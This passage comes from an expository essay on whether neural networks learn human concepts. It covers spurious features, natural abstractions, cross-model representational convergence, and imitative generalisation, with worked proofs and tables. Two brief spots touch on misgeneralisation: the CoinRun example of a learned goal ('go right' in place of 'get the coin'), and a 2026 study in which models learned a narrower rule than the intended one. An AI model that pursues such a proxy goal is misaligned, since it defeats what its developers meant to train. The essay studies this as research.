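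Ziegler reasonably thinks such failures make the result too unclear to show that the method can't work. The classifier was small, most of the contractors' passages were borderline, and the team retrained the classifier only a few times. Failures to understand a story should also be much rarer in the far more capable models of 2026, but a model that understands stories perfectly can still be wrong about what counts as an "injury".

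The need for control only partly justifies preferring the concepts people already have. To predict what a system will do, people need a rule they can understand and apply, but that rule can be new to them. But to correct the system, they need a standard for calling an answer wrong, and for "injury in a story" the only standard is what people would call an injury.

### Patterns that hold up

Many labels can be checked against a standard other than human judgment, such as a biopsy. These labels best support a more permissive view, which holds that a model may fairly learn any pattern that keeps predicting the label.

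Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sorts the features that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes:

| Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Defines the class | The shape of a sweater |
| Typical of the class, and people use it | Pleats or shoelaces |
| Typical of the class, but people don't use it | Fine texture found in sweaters |
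| Peculiar to the dataset | Certain colors or backgrounds |

Freiesleben thinks networks use all four kinds, and speculates that people use only a small fraction of the useful concepts. Only the features in the last row are spurious under this scheme. Those features are familiar to people, whereas the fine texture is not, so how strange a pattern seems is a poor guide to whether it will fail.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts. An artefact is a pattern produced by the instrument rather than the thing under study, like the bright spots a camera lens adds to a picture of the sun. On this approach, people should find out where an unfamiliar pattern comes from before discarding it, as they would with an odd reading from a new instrument. For instance, alterations that fool only one network are artefacts of that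 network.

A concept may also be non-human only temporarily. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this test, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and distance from a particular handwritten "1" became a human concept when Casper thought of it.

Whether a pattern "holds up" is hard to settle because it depends on where the pattern is used and how people respond to it. Chest drains would go on predicting collapsed lungs in any hospital that only took X-rays after treatment, but someone looking for untreated patients would still have good reason to call the pattern spurious. Other patterns last only until people respond to them. Freiesleben describes a loan model whose approval an applicant could gain by buying a bird, because people with more pets repay more often. Buying a bird doesn't make anybody more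 creditworthy, so the pattern would weaken once applicants heard about it.

To know in advance whether a pattern will hold in new conditions, people need some idea of why it predicts the label. They can work this out for pets and drains. If nobody can describe the pattern, they can only keep testing it in new conditions and hope they have thought of the right ones. Such a pattern may still be right, but it is harder to trust because it needs more testing.

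### Whether learners converge anyway

If all capable learners end up with the same concepts, designers may not have to choose between human concepts and patterns that work. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls one version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of any part of the world matter only nearby, and a short summary is enough to predict its effects far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

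Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the parts by some hidden quantity, such as the temperature of a gas when X₁ and X₂ are distant portions of it. The theorem uses two conditions:

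- Mediation: for anyone who knows the quantity, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the quantity.

Temperature meets both. Suppose that Alice's quantity A meets the redundancy condition, so that A = f(X₁) = g(X₂), and that Bob's quantity B meets the mediation condition. Then B determines A:

1. Fix the value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
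2. So f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
3. But they are always equal, since both are A.
4. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies.
5. So once B is fixed, A is fixed.

If Alice's quantity meets both conditions, she can therefore be sure it is a function of whatever Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other quantity has this guarantee, since Bob might use X₁ or X₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate.

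The theorem does not apply to sparse parity. If we split a random string of bits into two halves, with some of the hidden positions in each, neither half determines the parity, so the redundancy condition fails. The halves are also already independent, so Bob doesn't need a hidden quantity, and nothing in his model has to correspond to Alice's parity.

A quantity can also meet both conditions even if people can't see it. The invented cats and dogs, for example, differ by tiny independent amounts in their 3,072 color values. Either half of the values is enough to identify the animal 97.5% of the time, and the two halves are independent once the animal is fixed. The animal is therefore very nearly a natural latent of the color values, though nobody could identify it from them by eye.

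Readers raised other doubts in the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*. One accepted that good abstractions exist but doubted that there is a single best set. Another expected "tree" to be a natural abstraction but "justice" to depend on the accidents of human evolution. A third described how traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress against an imagined island, whose purpose Western anthropologists found very hard to understand.

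Wentworth replied that minds needn't all use the same abstractions. For example, people on a tropical island may have no use for "snow". He claims that natural abstractions are well separated, so two minds with nearly the same concept of snow have exactly the same one. That would explain how children learn words from a few examples. The claim fits "snow" better than "injury", because people had to make a specific decision about how "injury" applies to vampires.

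In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one learns from images and another from text. Their main test uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image and its caption, they find the ten other images that a vision network represents most like that image and the ten other captions that a language model represents most like that caption. They then measure how many image-caption pairs the two lists share.

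*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a 13.5% overlap between the closest matches chosen by one vision network and one language model, against about 1% by chance. The overlap fell to 0.8% when the models chose from 15 million image-caption pairs. Two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 35% and 62% as the collection grew. With few candidates, both kinds of model may match a car with the only other similar car. With millions, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap held steady when each list of matches could grow to 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

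Koepke's team also found that language models had tended to agree more with vision networks as they improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but that the newest models no longer fit this trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions were partly to blame. The correlation between a model's score on a knowledge test and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 on two sets of shorter captions. The overlap reached just over 30%, compared with about 50% for models of the same kind. But they again used 1,024 pairs, so their results also concern broad categories.

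*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the internal directions that make a model produce particular words. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lines up the directions in a language model with those in a vision model. Adding a word's rotated direction to one region of an image changes which object a model reports there. This is better evidence of agreement between models than similarity alone, because it shows that the shared structure affects what models do. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored higher on one common measure of similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the resemblance may come from the architecture. It also found that language models agree more in how they represent their inputs than in how they reason about them.

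*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structure doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Two networks trained on the same chest X-rays could match perfectly because both represent the drain.

The concepts that networks share would help designers only if they were also human concepts. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. But those models learned from photographs and sentences made by people, which may explain the match. Chess offers a cleaner case because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and a 2021 study cited in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* found many human chess concepts inside it. AI Impacts still considers it an open question whether networks generally learn human concepts. Networks also converge on patterns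 that people miss, since the same faint changes to a photograph can fool many different networks.

Even a large overlap between the biases of people and neural networks could leave out the concepts that matter most. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that both must prefer simple rules, because no learner can generalize without that preference. They might share 99% of their biases for this reason alone. But a preference for simple rules doesn't by itself select the goals people want. In CoinRun, "go to the right-hand end" is at least as simple as "get the coin".

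Recent attempts to train good conduct into language models suggest that an intended concept can generalise well beyond the training task, but that developers can't yet rely on this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas then fell to almost zero, although the two tasks look quite different. Training on situations resembling that test also improved the test score, but made no difference in separate audits, as one would expect if the models had learned a narrower rule than the intended one. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts.

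### Letting people judge an explicit guide

Designers could also avoid relying on the network's own extrapolation. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a proposal by Paul Christiano, with whom Barnes worked at OpenAI. A computer searches for a guide to the data, which Barnes calls z, and people judge whether the guide is plausible and use it to label new cases. The search looks for the z that maximizes

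log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z).

P_H(z) is the probability that people assign to the guide z before seeing any data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that people with the guide assign to the correct label y for the example x, and the sum runs over all the training examples. The formula applies Bayes' theorem to human judgments, while the machine does the enormous amount of reading.

In Barnes's example, every husky in the training photographs is on snow, but some of those in the new photographs are on grass. The procedure goes like this:

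1. People rate sample guides for plausibility and use them to label sample photographs.
2. Networks learn to predict these human judgments, so that the search can score far more guides than people could read.
3. The search finds the guide with the highest score.
4. People use that guide to label some of the new photographs.
5. A last network learns to imitate those labels and handles the remaining new photographs.

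The last network learns from photographs like the ones it will have to classify, so it never has to extrapolate from snow to grass, but people do extrapolate. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" fit the training photographs equally well, and people find the first far more plausible.

The formula doesn't always protect against the snow guide, however. Suppose people give the fluffy-dog guide a prior of one in a thousand and the snow guide one in a million. Suppose also that snow is easier to recognize, so that people with the snow guide give each correct label a probability of 99%, compared with 90% for the other guide. The scores are then:

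| Guide | Prior only | After 50 photographs | After 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | −6.9 | −12.2 | −17.4 |
| White lower half | −13.8 | −14.3 | −14.8 |

The snow guide becomes the preferred guide after 73 photographs. With enough data, a cue's slightly better fit will outweigh any fixed bias against it, unless people rule the cue out completely or the data includes a husky on grass.

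By the same arithmetic, people can accept strange rules that are correct. If people apply a guide's instruction to "count the ones at positions 4, 17 and 31" without mistakes, 60 labeled strings favor it over guessing by a factor of 2⁶⁰, which is enough to overcome a prior of one in a billion billion. People would not have found the rule themselves, but they can check and use it. Imitative generalization could therefore cover many rules that people can understand but not infer, if the search finds them.

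Finding them is one of the hard parts. If the guide is a text, there is no gradient to use for improving it, and a text containing everything a vision network knows would be extremely long. Barnes suggests that other AI systems could help people use long guides, but notes that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. The guide could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but someone would have to check the notes. If a note calls a snow detector a husky detector, the guide fits the training photographs just as well, and only a careful reading of the network would expose the mistake. Such a reading can fail even for networks with a few hundred weights.

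Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements, which is why they need science. Barnes answered that nobody has a better prior than the best one people can reach with AI help, and that people who trusted the network's prior more could adopt it. Ngo also asked why not just train a network to give explanations with its predictions and penalize explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would tie those explanations to the network's actual reasoning. In imitative generalization, a guide gets a score only when people use it to make predictions.

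That safeguard would also lose most of the network's accuracy on retinal photographs. People who had learned one of the clues to a patient's sex in these images still did little better than guessing, so a guide built on such clues would score poorly. To do better, the guide would need to have people use measuring tools, and somebody would first have to work out what to measure. Barnes calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm.
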